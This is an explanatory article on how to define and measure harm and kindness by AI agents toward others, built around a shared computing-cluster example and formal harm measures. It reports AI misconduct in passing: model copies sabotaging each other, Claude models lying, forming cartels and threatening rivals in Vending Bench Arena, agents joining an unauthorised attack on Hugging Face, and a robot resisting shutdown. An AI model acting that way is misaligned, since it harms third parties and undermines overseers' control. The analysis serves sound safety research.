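# Defining and measuring kind and harmful behaviour of AI agents toward others

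## Four questions to ask about an act that affects another agent

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running programs, sending messages or spending money, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Many of these actions leave another AI agent, a person or an animal better or worse off. Researchers who study kind and harmful behaviour in AI agents try to describe these effects precisely and find out what caused them. They use tools from causal modelling and game theory, and much of their recent evidence comes from experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

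These questions are of practical interest largely because agents deal with one another. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) describes models that hand parts of a task to other models, review one another's work and run experiments on one another. Someone who reads the records of such an exchange can usually tell which agent ended up worse off, but cannot tell why from the outcome alone.

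### Agents, payoffs and causal models

The everyday sense of "agent", anything that acts, is too loose for judging conduct. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm passes this test because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe fails because it would lie there even if the pipe were too wide for it to block. In the paper's smallest worked example, a mouse starts on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, so heading right finds the cheese 70% of the time and heading left 30%. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1 and the mouse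 learns of the change, it heads left instead, so it passes the test.

This definition is awkward for machines because a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) often stops learning, and so stops adapting, once training ends. Kenton and colleagues accept this and count the system together with its training process as the agent. So the reason for a harmful habit may lie in the training, and the finished system need not work anything out when it acts.

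The other basic terms are easiest to fix with an example. Agent A shares a computing cluster, a group of machines that run jobs from a common queue, with agent B. A has four options:

| A's action | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the queue | 10 | 0 |
| Share it | 9 | 6 |
| Cancel B's jobs | 9 | −4 |
| Stay out | 0 | 8 |

A payoff is a number for how well an outcome serves an agent's own task. A policy is the rule that takes an agent from what it knows to what it does, such as "share if somebody is waiting, otherwise fill the queue". The objective is what the policy serves to maximise. If A's objective is A's payoff alone, A fills the queue, because 10 is the largest number in A's column. But A's objective may also add or subtract B's payoff. The table lists only payoffs, so an observer has to infer the objective.

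B's payoff here stands in for B's welfare only in a narrow sense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "welfare" in the same sense, to mean how far a group of agents achieve their objectives, and sets wellbeing aside. Cassel and colleagues call it uncertain and contested whether language models have any interests of their own. If B were a person or an animal, the column would need a different measure.

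The last tool is the causal model, a diagram in which each arrow runs from one thing to another that it directly influences. In the cluster, one arrow runs from A's action to the number of free slots, another from the free slots to B's finished jobs, and so on to B's payoff. We can set one element to a different value and follow the arrows to see what would have happened. If A had shared, B would have had 6 instead of 0.

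An ordinary causal diagram represents every element in the same way. An influence diagram distinguishes decisions, chance events and payoffs, but allows only one decision-maker. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains that the multi-agent version treats the other party's decision as strategic too. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses a causal diagram of this kind to model a worker deciding whether to attend university and a firm deciding whether to offer a job.

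Such diagrams can also separate the different ways an act causes an effect. In an example from *Agent Incentives* (2021), a website shows its user political or apolitical posts, and the choice affects the user's clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. One can then ask how many clicks the site would have got if the user had held the opinions that apolitical posts produce. The matching question for the cluster is whether A would still have wanted to fill the queue if something else had kept B's jobs from running.

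### Why other agents make the judgement hard

Two driverless cars on the same road both lose if they collide, so their interests nearly coincide. Constant-sum settings are at the other extreme, because the total is fixed and whatever one side gains another loses. Hammond and colleagues place the vast majority of real strategic interactions between these extremes and call them mixed-motive. The cluster is mixed-motive because its four rows add up to 10, 15, 5 and 8, with sharing producing the most in total, but A would gain one unit by refusing to share.

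In settings like this, someone can lose even though no one wanted them to. The winner of an auction leaves the other bidders with nothing, and no one infers malice. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Other diners can't get a table, though the assistant was only serving its user. Making each agent faithful to its own user does not solve the problem, because the users' interests may diverge.

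Competition can innocently explain B's loss, but it doesn't always excuse it, because competition could also make agents spiteful. Hammond and colleagues think it plausible that training agents against one another, or selecting them by relative performance, favours spite and vengefulness, since a rival's loss then counts as a gain.

Agents can misjudge each other's intent. In one experiment, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told three copies of one model to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language (*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026). At first, the copies did not know about each other. With every model tested, they soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Some runs ended in a truce, and in many of these the agents had recognised that the others were following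 conflicting instructions. The initial obstruction was a by-product of incompatible assignments, but the later sabotage was deliberate, and a judge who saw only the damaged files could easily have confused the two.

### The four questions

Four questions keep these things apart:

1. How large was the effect? By how much did the recipient, whoever the act made better or worse off, end up above or below where it would otherwise have been?
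2. Did the agent foresee the effect, in the sense of giving it a substantial probability when it acted?
3. Did the agent aim at the effect? Did it choose the act for the sake of that effect, as a means or as an end?
4. Does the agent's objective depend on the recipient's welfare, so that it would give up some of its own payoff to raise or lower the recipient's?

Words like "foresee" and "aim" can lead readers to picture a person inside the machine. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) addresses this concern by tying intention to a testable property, how an agent's choice would change if the circumstances changed. The four questions require only this notion of intention and do not assume that the agent has feelings.

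Suppose A has filled the queue and B has finished nothing, which leaves B 6 worse off than if they had shared. At least four explanations fit this outcome.

Four different stories could explain why agent A filled a shared job queue and kept agent B's jobs from running. In the first, A did not know that B existed. The queue looked empty, so A submitted everything it had. In the second, A saw B's jobs waiting but filled the queue anyway because it preferred running 10 jobs to running 9. B's loss neither helped A's plan nor deterred A. In the third, A wanted B's jobs stalled because they would have slowed the disk that A's jobs read from. A padded the queue with dummy jobs to keep them out, and would not have done so if B had been idle. In the fourth, A values B's failure in itself and would take trouble to bring it about even if the disk were fast enough for both.

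The table helps somewhat to distinguish the last of these from the rest. Cancelling B's jobs leaves A with 9 instead of the 10 it would get from filling the queue, so an A that understands its options and cares only about its own payoff never cancels. An A that does cancel gives up one unit to push B from 0 down to −4. Spite would explain this, but so would a positional preference, the wish to finish ahead of others whatever the absolute amounts, since cancelling widens A's lead from 10 to 13. A faint dislike of B would not show in A's choice, because as long as A values its own unit more than B's further loss of 4, it fills the queue just as an indifferent agent would.

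The same stages apply to kindness. Suppose A shares and B gets 6. A may have misjudged how many machines its own jobs needed and left the rest free by accident. Its operator may have capped its use at half the cluster, so that A can see that B benefits but would keep to the cap even if B did not exist. A may be making room because it needs a data file that B's jobs will produce. Or it may give up the unit so that B's work gets done, expecting nothing in return. Only the last case is altruism. It is close to what Cassel and colleagues call welfare regard, which means considering how one's actions might benefit or harm others "for their own sake", apart from any use those others may have. Their tests score behaviour that looks like such regard, but they acknowledge that they cannot show that regard caused it.

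An effect can also help one recipient and hurt another. *Be Considerate*, a paper on training agents to take others into account, makes this point after observing that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. For example, A's full queue would benefit a third agent that was waiting for B to fail. The questions therefore apply to each recipient separately.

### Why one answer does not give the next

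Each of the four questions needs its own answer, because a large loss does not prove foresight and clear foresight does not prove intent. Several examples in Ward and colleagues show this. In one, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would have lit the fire even if the car had been doomed anyway. He did intend to get the insurance money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if the money had been coming to him regardless.

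An agent's objective also can't be inferred from its aim. Their coffee-fetching robot resists anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives. It aims to defeat that person's attempt as a means of getting the coffee, and its objective doesn't include whether the person fares well or badly. An observer who called the robot hostile would be right about its aim but wrong about its motive, and would probably mispredict its behaviour, because the robot has no further reason to resist once the coffee has arrived.

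Depending on what it believes, an agent can also cause the outcome it wants without intending to. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and his driving killed him, but he did not intend to cause the death in that way.

A "no" is not conclusive either. Suppose A sends the command to cancel B's jobs and the cluster rejects it because A lacks permission. B has lost nothing, but the attempt is still strong evidence about A. Or suppose A cancels the jobs because it believes they have frozen and are wasting B's allowance. B then loses ten compared with sharing, though A may have acted out of concern for B.

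The rejected command illustrates the difference between an agent's capabilities, what it is able to do, and its propensities, what it tends to do. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, draws this distinction and gives deception as an example: an agent that is able to deceive may not be inclined to. If A has no permission to cancel jobs, its record will show no cancellations, but that doesn't indicate what A would do with permission. Similarly, an A that never works out how to fill the queue will look generous only because it lacks the ability. A single kind or harmful act is also weak evidence of a tendency.

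### Who needs the answer

Developers need to know why A stalled B because the remedy depends on the reason. If A did not know about B, it needs a view of the whole queue. If A knew and went ahead, a rule against crowding others out, or a charge for it, may be enough. If A stalled B to get a faster disk, adding a second disk removes the reason. These remedies do little if A's objective rewards B's loss, because A would keep looking for other ways to cause it. In that case, developers have to change the training.

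*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) describes one such case, in which Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a test where agents compete in business. Anthropic traced the behaviour to business-specific training and to training meant to make the models resistant to adversarial agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8. It is still unclear whether harming rivals was ever a goal in itself or only a means to profit.

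Evaluators, who test models before and after release, have had few multi-agent tests to build on. Anderson finds that the only ones in the system cards developers publish with their models are Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for definitions and measures of agents' tendencies. These include altruism, which it describes as choosing actions that benefit others at a material cost to oneself, and positional preferences, under which it also places spite. The foundation does not assume that more altruism is always better. An agent that always gives way is easy to exploit, and the foundation doubts that many people would deploy one.

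Investigators have to answer these questions after an incident. In 2026 roughly 700 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Cassel and colleagues, the evaluation organisation METR found that agents joined from "a general inclination to help their peers", and that some risked their own task scores to test techniques for the others. The agents appear to have acted altruistically toward each other while harming Hugging Face, but commentators dispute their motive. Some attribute the conduct to a kind of advance commitment among similar agents, and others to habits reinforced by training in groups. Cassel and colleagues add that the agents may have treated the whole swarm as themselves, in which case the sacrifices were not for anybody else.

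## Measuring how much an act harmed or helped

An evaluator has to decide who the recipients of an act are before measuring how much it harmed or helped them. If the Hugging Face attackers count as a single agent, for example, their sacrifices had no recipient and there is no benefit to measure. The evaluator must also choose a measure of how well a recipient fares and an outcome to compare with the actual one. Any of these choices can change whether an act is measured as a harm or a benefit.

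### Recipients

When A fills the queue in the cluster, it affects B, the obvious recipient, and also whoever B works for, say a researcher who loses the results she is waiting for. An evaluator who counts both may count one loss twice, because B's payoff mostly measures how well B serves her. Counting only B goes wrong when their interests differ, for instance when B is running jobs she no longer needs. It is safer to list B and the researcher separately, and to add their losses only where each loses something the other doesn't.

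Headcounts are easy to manipulate. If B's operator splits B into ten smaller agents, the number of harmed agents rises tenfold even though the same jobs run late. Someone who lists the recipients after reading the logs can also leave out those whose outcomes don't support the verdict they want.

Measuring harm also requires choosing whose standard applies. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) normally uses the recipient's own utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the recipient prefers more, but it allows exceptions. For example, one might use the parent's utilities to judge whether a parent harms a child by refusing the child ice cream. An exception could also apply to an AI recipient with goals that its operator never wanted it to have.

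### Welfare measures

If B learned its task by reinforcement learning, its reward is already a number and needs no interpretation. But the scale is arbitrary, so multiplying B's reward by ten makes every measured harm to B ten times larger, though B fares no differently. Mistakes in the design of the reward also carry over into the measure. If B earns reward for each job it submits, whether or not the job runs, A can raise B's reward by accepting jobs that crash.

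Counting completed tasks avoids this problem if someone checks the work, and it suits language models, which usually earn no reward after training. But the count is coarse. Filling the queue and cancelling B's jobs may both leave B with nothing finished, even though cancelling makes B worse off by another 4. An agent that scores points for helpfulness could also finish a dozen of B's trivial tasks and neglect the one that matters.

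Some losses appear only later. If A uses up B's computing allowance for the month, B may finish today's jobs but be unable to run tomorrow's. A measure of B's remaining options (what B could still do from its current state) detects that loss immediately, and it doesn't require knowing B's goals. But it also counts options B would never use, so giving B access to a hundred useless tools would register as helping it.

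Preferences come closest to what economists usually mean by welfare, and they cover things that no log records, such as a patient's dislike of a particular treatment. But recipients can be misinformed. Beckers and colleagues discuss Barney, who believes that one pill will cure him completely and that adding another will cure him only partly. The reverse is true, so getting what he prefers leaves him only partly cured. A recipient can also exaggerate its losses to win compensation, and A can change B's preferences rather than B's outcome.

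Much of what matters for a person or an animal is experience, such as pain or comfort. An observer can judge it only from behaviour, bodily signs and reports, and nobody knows whether an AI recipient has any experience to measure. B's column in the cluster includes none of this.

### Baselines

Suppose A shares and B gets 6. If A would otherwise have stayed out, B would have had 8, so sharing harmed B by 2. If A would otherwise have filled the queue, B would have had nothing, and sharing benefited B by 6. Measured against sharing itself, the act made no difference. B's gain or loss from each act looks like this:

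| A's action | Against Stay out | Against Share | Against Fill the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the queue | −8 | −6 | 0 |
| Share it | −2 | 0 | +6 |
| Cancel B's jobs | −12 | −10 | −4 |
| Stay out | 0 | +2 | +8 |

The gaps between acts are the same in every column. Filling the queue always leaves B 6 lower than sharing would. So an evaluator who only wants to know which of two acts was worse for B can ignore the baseline, at least when outcomes are certain. The baseline does affect whether an act counts as harmful and how large the harm is.

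Staying out is the natural baseline for measuring what difference A's presence made, but on a shared machine it counts every user as harming every other. Sharing is the better baseline if the cluster has a rule that users share, though the result is then only as fair as the rule. Filling the queue could be the baseline if that is what A usually does, but then an agent with bad habits counts as harming nobody when it keeps to them, and as helping whenever it behaves better. Threats make this problem worse. If A announces that it will cancel B's jobs and then only fills the queue, A has "benefited" B by 4 compared with the threat.

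The best protection is to base the baseline on something A doesn't control, such as the cluster's written rules, and to choose it before anyone reads the logs. Where there are no rules, it makes sense to report the harm under two baselines so readers can see how much the results differ.

### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

Philosophers disagree about what harm is. Ben Bradley called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it. Under the most widely accepted definition, the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if she would have been better off overall had the agent not done it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off.

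Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula. Let a be the act, x the circumstances and y the outcome that followed. Let ā be a default action, which serves as the baseline, and y′ an outcome that the default action might have produced. U is the recipient's utility. For outcomes that one can list, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

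where the sum runs over every possible y′. The probability is the chance that the default action would have led to y′, given everything that in fact happened. The max keeps only the cases in which the recipient would have done better under the default. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit, and averaging over the outcomes an act might have gives the expected harm before anyone acts. In the cluster each act has one certain outcome, so the formula reduces to the subtractions in the table.

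Comparing an act with what would have happened without it is useful when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a disease might kill half of untreated patients. A gentle drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A risky drug cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive. But the gentle drug kills nobody who would have lived without it, so its expected harm compared with no treatment is 0. The risky drug kills the 20% who are allergic to it, and half of them would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1.

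The difference in expected utility between an act and the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. This is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for the gentle drug and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for the risky drug. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore has no reason to prefer the gentle drug and may give people the risky one.

Richens and colleagues call an act strictly harmful if some other act offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. They prove that if the recipient's utility depends on outcomes and not just on which act the agent picks, the environment can change so that maximising expected utility becomes strictly harmful. If at least two acts other than the default meet this condition, then for any objective that depends only on the act, the circumstances and the outcome, some change in the environment makes maximising that objective strictly harmful. Such objectives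 include rewards learned from human feedback, and retraining in the new environment doesn't help.

The proof compares environments with identical records. Each act has the same success rate in every environment, but succeeds for different people. In one environment, most of the patients a drug kills would have recovered without it, while in another, most would have died anyway. The objective depends only on the records, so it ranks the acts identically in both, even though the less harmful act differs between them.

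This result is weaker than it may sound. For expected utility, the proof constructs a tie between two acts, which a maximiser may break either way. Whether an act counts as harmful also depends on a default action that somebody has to specify. Still, the drug example shows that such ties aren't far-fetched.

Richens and colleagues propose that an agent maximise utility minus λ times the harm, where λ sets how averse the agent is to causing harm. With any positive λ, this objective is never strictly harmful. In their example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies by 20, so where she would have lost $100 she now loses $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never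 takes the $10, however strong the penalty. It shrinks or cancels the investment instead, because it treats ordinary market swings like losses it caused. The harm-averse assistant takes the $10 if λ is above about 12 and multiplies by 20 if λ is lower.

A little harm aversion can greatly reduce harm with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues used a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, based on clinical trials, and found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% but the drug's effect by only 2%.

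Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Recovery rates give only an upper limit on the share of patients harmed, which can't exceed the share who recover untreated or the share who die under treatment. This limit is 20% for both drugs, so recovery rates alone can't distinguish them. Harm is easier to measure in software. In a simulation, as Richens and colleagues point out, an evaluator knows the random inputs and can compute the alternative directly. For the cluster, that would mean replaying the afternoon with the same jobs and random seeds, but with A sharing. If B is a language model whose randomness nobody can fix, repeated replays give only an average difference, not what would have happened on that afternoon.

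### Harm as a shortfall the act caused

Beckers and colleagues compare the recipient's outcome with a baseline level of welfare, which they call the default utility. They think comparing the act with one default action is the wrong test. The baseline may be what people in the recipient's position normally get or have a right to expect, and the evaluator has to argue for it case by case.

Under this definition, an act harms a recipient if the outcome is worse than the default utility and if performing that act, rather than some alternative open to the agent, caused that outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, one replaces the act with the alternative and works out what would follow. One can also hold other facts at their actual values, which a simple counterfactual test doesn't allow.

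This definition only separates harm from no harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, add an amount:

harm = max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

Here d is the default utility, u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome, and u(o′) is the utility of the better outcome under the alternative. If several alternatives qualify, the largest figure is used. Because of the min, the agent is not blamed for failing to provide what it could not have provided. Suppose a $20 tip is customary, but the restaurant takes tips only in cash and a diner has only $5 in cash. If she leaves $1, she harms the waiter by the $4 she could have added, not by the full $19 shortfall from the customary tip.

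If the default in the cluster is 6, which is what B gets when A shares, then filling the queue harms B by 6 and cancelling harms B by 10, while sharing and staying out do no harm. With a default of 8, sharing harms B by 2. With a default of 0, only cancelling harms B, by 4. These harms match the losses in the table because nothing in the cluster is uncertain and no third party interferes.

Beckers and colleagues calculate that the gentle drug harms 16% of patients and the risky one 20%, while Richens and colleagues calculate 0% and 10%. The 16% are patients who die on the gentle drug but would have survived on the risky one. Beckers and colleagues count them as harmed because their method considers every available treatment and takes being cured as the default. They object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that people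 normally judge a medicine against a placebo, and that a patient whom the gentle drug fails to save has missed a benefit.

There is a case for keeping both figures, 0 and 16%. A regulator can use the placebo comparison to find out whether a drug injures people, and a hospital can use the comparison with every treatment to find out how many deaths a perfect choice of drug would have avoided. But the 16% is a poor measure of what the doctor did wrong, because a doctor can't see in advance who is allergic.

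### When the loss would have come anyway

Suppose A fills the queue at noon, and another agent, C, would have filled it a minute later if A had left any room. Under the simple counterfactual comparison, A did no harm, because B would have ended up with nothing whatever A did. That seems wrong, and it would give an excuse to any agent operating among others that would take whatever it left.

Philosophers call this preemption. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before being hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him. Intuitively, the heart attack harmed him. Their definition gives the same result because it lets us hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. With that fixed, Batman would have lived if he had not had the heart attack. In the cluster, we hold fixed that C submitted nothing. If A had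 shared, B would then have had 6, so A's harm is 6.

Richens and colleagues get the same result by letting the evaluator ignore chosen causal paths, in this case the path from A's act through C's reaction to B's jobs. Beckers and colleagues object that this method includes no principle for choosing which paths to ignore, so an evaluator could choose them to get the answer they want.

Richens and colleagues think the freedom is necessary. They describe a thief who steals $1 from Bob and so prevents a better thief from stealing $2. Most people would say the thief harmed Bob. They also describe someone who shoots Bob dead, painlessly, because it is the only way to stop a captor from torturing him to death. Many would say the shooter did not harm Bob. The causal structure is the same in both cases, so no formula based only on that structure can give both answers.

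They also argue that the causal account counts too much as harm. Suppose an officer fails to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, another sharpshooter would have fired instead, so the soldier would have died either way. But if we hold fixed that the other sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have worked, and the account implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

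Beckers and colleagues have a partial answer to cases like the shooter's. They distinguish harm from strict harm, which also requires that the alternative would not have led to something even worse. Their example is a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse crash with a stationary car. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but not strictly. Bob claims he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If he is right and alerting him counts as an alternative, the harm was strict. The dispute is then about what the car could have done, which engineers can at least investigate.

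For agents like A, it seems best to report both the total and the direct effect. An operator needs the total effect on B, which is 0, to decide whether restraining A alone would have helped. The direct effect, which is −6, is more informative about A's conduct. Dividing a loss among several agents that all contributed to it is a further problem.

### Failing to benefit

Suppose Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so if we measure harm by comparison with the gift Batman nearly made, keeping them was harmful, though hardly anyone would call it that.

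Both accounts avoid the conclusion through their choice of baseline. For Richens and colleagues, the default action is to give nothing, so Batman does no harm by keeping the clubs. For Beckers and colleagues, the default utility is that of having no clubs, and Robin hasn't fallen below it. But if Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs every season, Beckers and colleagues think it plausible that Batman harmed him. They say the same about withholding a tip from a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

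The 2 units B loses when A shares the cluster instead of staying out could be a harm or merely a benefit that A didn't provide. A harmed B if B had reserved the whole cluster for the afternoon, but had no duty to stay away if the cluster was open to all. The payoffs don't show who was entitled to what, so an evaluator has to look that up.

Measuring harm against a default action can still give a different result from measuring it against a default utility, and both methods have awkward cases. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the medicine. If following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is zero, which Beckers and colleagues think is clearly wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is just a point of comparison and implies no approval. Someone who wants to know what the medicine did should compare it with no treatment.

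In their counterexample to default utilities, Alice keeps her golf clubs, and Eve robs Bob, whom she would have left alone if he had been holding a club. The robbery counts as a harm only if the default utility is higher than the utility of being robbed. But then Alice, who knew nothing of Eve, also counts as harming Bob, because giving him the clubs would have kept him above the default. Agents that share resources will often be in Alice's position, since almost anything one agent declines to do might have protected another from somebody. For such agents, a default action fixed in advance for each agent seems easier to defend.

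### Rabin's kindness function

When no rule or custom supplies a baseline, an evaluator can derive one from the options themselves. The economist Matthew Rabin showed how in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993). He wanted to model people who help those who help them and hurt those who hurt them, so he needed a measure of how kindly one player treats another.

The reference point is halfway between the highest payoff A could give B and the lowest, excluding inefficient options from the lowest. An option is inefficient if another would make one of them better off and neither worse off. Cancelling is inefficient in the cluster, because sharing gives A the same 9 and B much more. That leaves payoffs to B of 0, 6 and 8, so the midpoint is (8 + 0) / 2 = 4. Kindness is B's payoff minus this midpoint, divided by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs A could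 give B, this time including inefficient options. Those payoffs range from −4 to 8, so the divisor is 12.

| A's action | B's payoff | Distance from 4 | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 8 | +4 | 0.33 |
| Share it | 6 | +2 | 0.17 |
| Fill the queue | 0 | −4 | −0.33 |
| Cancel B's jobs | −4 | −8 | −0.67 |

The scores have no units, which helps when comparing tests with different payoffs. They can fall to −1 but never rise above 0.5, so a kind act is closer to the end of the scale than an unkind act with a score of equal size.

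Leaving out inefficient options keeps A from looking kind simply because it could have been pointlessly cruel and wasn't. *How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games* (2017) defines kindness from the midpoint between the best and worst of all payoffs. In the cluster that midpoint is 2, so filling the queue falls only 2 short of it instead of 4.

Rabin's version reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If A had no way to cancel B's jobs, the scale would run from 0 to 8 and filling the queue would score −0.5. Adding the cancel command raises the score to −0.33. If cancelling gave A 11 instead of 9, it would no longer be inefficient. The midpoint would then drop to 2 and filling the queue would score −0.17, although neither that act nor its effect on B had changed. A test that uses this function should therefore give the same list of options to all the agents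 it compares.

The function also depends on what A expects B to do. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) uses a related measure without the final division. In one of its games, the first player can choose a fair outcome that gives the other player 5. Otherwise, the other player gets 9 or 1. If the first player believes the 9 has probability p, choosing the fair outcome has a kindness of 2 − 4p. The choice is kind if the first player thinks 1 is more likely than 9, and unkind if they think 9 is more likely. An evaluator therefore can't compute the score from outcomes alone.

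The name "kindness" overstates what the function measures, because the function ignores both how much A loses and why A acted. Staying out scores twice as high as sharing, even though A gives up 9 more units for B to gain 2 more. An A that stayed out because its own jobs had crashed would still score 0.33, as long as it knew how its absence would affect B.

### Adding up over recipients

Most acts affect more than one recipient. Suppose the agent that was waiting for B to fail gains 6 from the full queue. That gain offsets the 6 that B loses compared with sharing, but it would be odd to report that A's act had no effect on others.

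Beckers and colleagues question even the simpler step of adding up harms. Doing so assumes that one unit means the same for everyone, which is hard to defend if B's units are finished jobs and another recipient's are days of pain. It also ignores who bears the harm. Most of us would feel very differently about a policy that does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people out of 100,000 if all 1,000 belonged to one poor minority than if chance had picked them. They suggest listing in advance the groups that a policy must not single out, and adding a fixed penalty to the total if the average harm in one of these groups exceeds the average over everyone by more than a set margin.

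Beckers and colleagues also use a familiar case in which a hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and save five patients with his organs. Adding up welfare favours killing him. They say that minimising harm does not favour it, if the default for everyone is to continue in their current state of health. But the patients are about to die, and if their default is instead to stay alive, leaving Billy alone harms all five by the same definition. Minimising harm then spares Billy only if the measure adds a penalty for singling him out. Because the verdict depends on the defaults, an evaluator ought to state them for every recipient.

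A policy that is certain to harm one known person causes the same expected total harm as one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of that harm, yet people object more to the first. One proposal is to adjust the probabilities to match how people respond to risk. This adjustment is unstable because people ignore some small risks and exaggerate others. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, many Americans drove instead of flying, and road deaths rose. Unadjusted probabilities seem preferable for measuring what an AI agent did, with a separate note of how concentrated the harm was.

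Whether benefits may cancel harms depends partly on whether the two are exact opposites. Richens and colleagues treat them as opposites and use λ to set how much extra weight a harm gets. If the risky drug has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, treatment is better than no treatment under their rule until λ reaches 3. Beckers and colleagues prefer a neutral zone, a range of outcomes that count as neither harm nor benefit. If guests at a child's birthday usually spend between $15 and $20 on a present, a present harms the child only if it costs less than that and benefits the child only if it costs more. In the cluster example, with a neutral zone from 5 to 7, sharing neither harms nor benefits B, staying out benefits B by 1, and filling the queue harms B by 5.

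Even for a single recipient, letting harm and benefit offset each other can hide who did what. Suppose A cancels B's jobs, and the cluster's operator notices and restores them, so that B ends up with 6, the same as if A had shared. With a default of 6, there is no harm under the causal account, because B hasn't fallen below the default. Richens and colleagues object to this in a parallel case, where a thief takes money from Bob and a sympathetic colleague gives him the same amount. Under their path-specific measure, A harmed B by 10 and the operator benefited B by 10.

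## Side effects, and harms that several agents cause together

If A cares only about its own payoff, it will fill the queue whether B loses 6 or 6,000. Whoever wrote A's objective may not have thought of B, but leaving B out gives B's welfare a weight of zero, so an agent pursuing that objective will accept any loss to B for the smallest gain of its own.

Early research on such side effects used gridworlds, simulated boards of squares on which an agent moves. In a typical accident, a robot broke a vase that stood on its shortest path. Researchers added penalties to the agent's reward, either for making states of the world harder to reach (relative reachability) or for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals (attainable utility preservation). *Be Considerate* points out that these penalties measure only what the acting agent will be able to do later. If A fills the queue but can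 still do everything it could do before, neither penalty counts B's loss.

### Adding other agents to the reward

*Be Considerate* proposes putting the others' prospects into the acting agent's reward. In the basic version, the acting agent works alone until it finishes, and then other agents use the same environment, following habits they have already learned. Along the way the acting agent earns its ordinary reward, r₁, multiplied by α₁. When it reaches a final state s′, its reward for that step becomes

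α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

V is a value function, which gives the total reward someone can expect from a given state onward. The designer may not know who will come next or what they will want, so the formula averages over several possible value functions, weighting each by its probability P(V). The factor γ discounts later rewards.

The agent is oblivious to others when the caring coefficient α₂ is 0, and it ignores its own reward when the other caring coefficient, α₁, is 0. The designer chooses the ratio α₂/α₁, which is a welfare weight. In the cluster, with α₁ at 1 and no discount, sharing is worth 9 + 6α₂ to A and filling the queue is worth 10, so A shares when α₂ exceeds 1/6. The paper acknowledges that the same formula could be misused to produce an agent that tries to make others worse off.

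Instead of averaging the value functions, the designer can use the lowest one, so that the agent protects whoever would fare worst, or can count only losses compared with the starting state. In one illustration, several agents want to play with the same doll, and the acting agent decides where to leave it. Averaging puts the doll near most of them, and the worst-case rule puts it as close as possible to the one farthest away. The losses-only rule leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one agent.

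The designer can also give each recipient a separate coefficient, but a high coefficient for one recipient can lead the agent to harm another. Suppose the acting agent, Alice and Bob all want to reach an exit and lose 1 point for each step, and Alice loses 20 points whenever someone walks on her flowers. If Alice's coefficient is 0, the acting agent cuts through her garden. If it is 1, the agent takes a longer path. If it is 10, the agent loses 50 points to build a fence, which also keeps Bob out and forces him to take the longer path.

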